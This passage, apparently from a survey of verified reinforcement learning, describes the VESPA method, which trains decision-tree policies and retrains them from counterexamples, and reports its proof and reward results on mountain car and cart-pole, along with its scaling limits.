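König and colleagues use decision trees instead of neural networks. Each leaf is a box with one action, so the policy needs no separate grid. When verification fails, their method, VESPA, traces the counterexample back to earlier states and starts half of the new training runs there. On a version of mountain car, 53 of 60 attempts ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. The same loop without counterexamples succeeded in 46. Few of the counterexamples were spurious, since 98.6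 per cent of the starting regions without a proof contained a real run that missed the goal.

Cart-pole was harder, and the verifier proved no policy safe for all 200 steps. It ran out of memory in 40 of 48 attempts. VESPA still raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93, compared with at least 85 without counterexamples. The average reward fell from 496 to 423, perhaps because the new training runs ended at step 200 while the reward is measured over up to 500 steps.

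Cart-pole has only four variables, and the largest system with a complete proof in these experiments has six. As with the regions in CT-BaB, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables, although refinement and merging neighbouring boxes can slow this.
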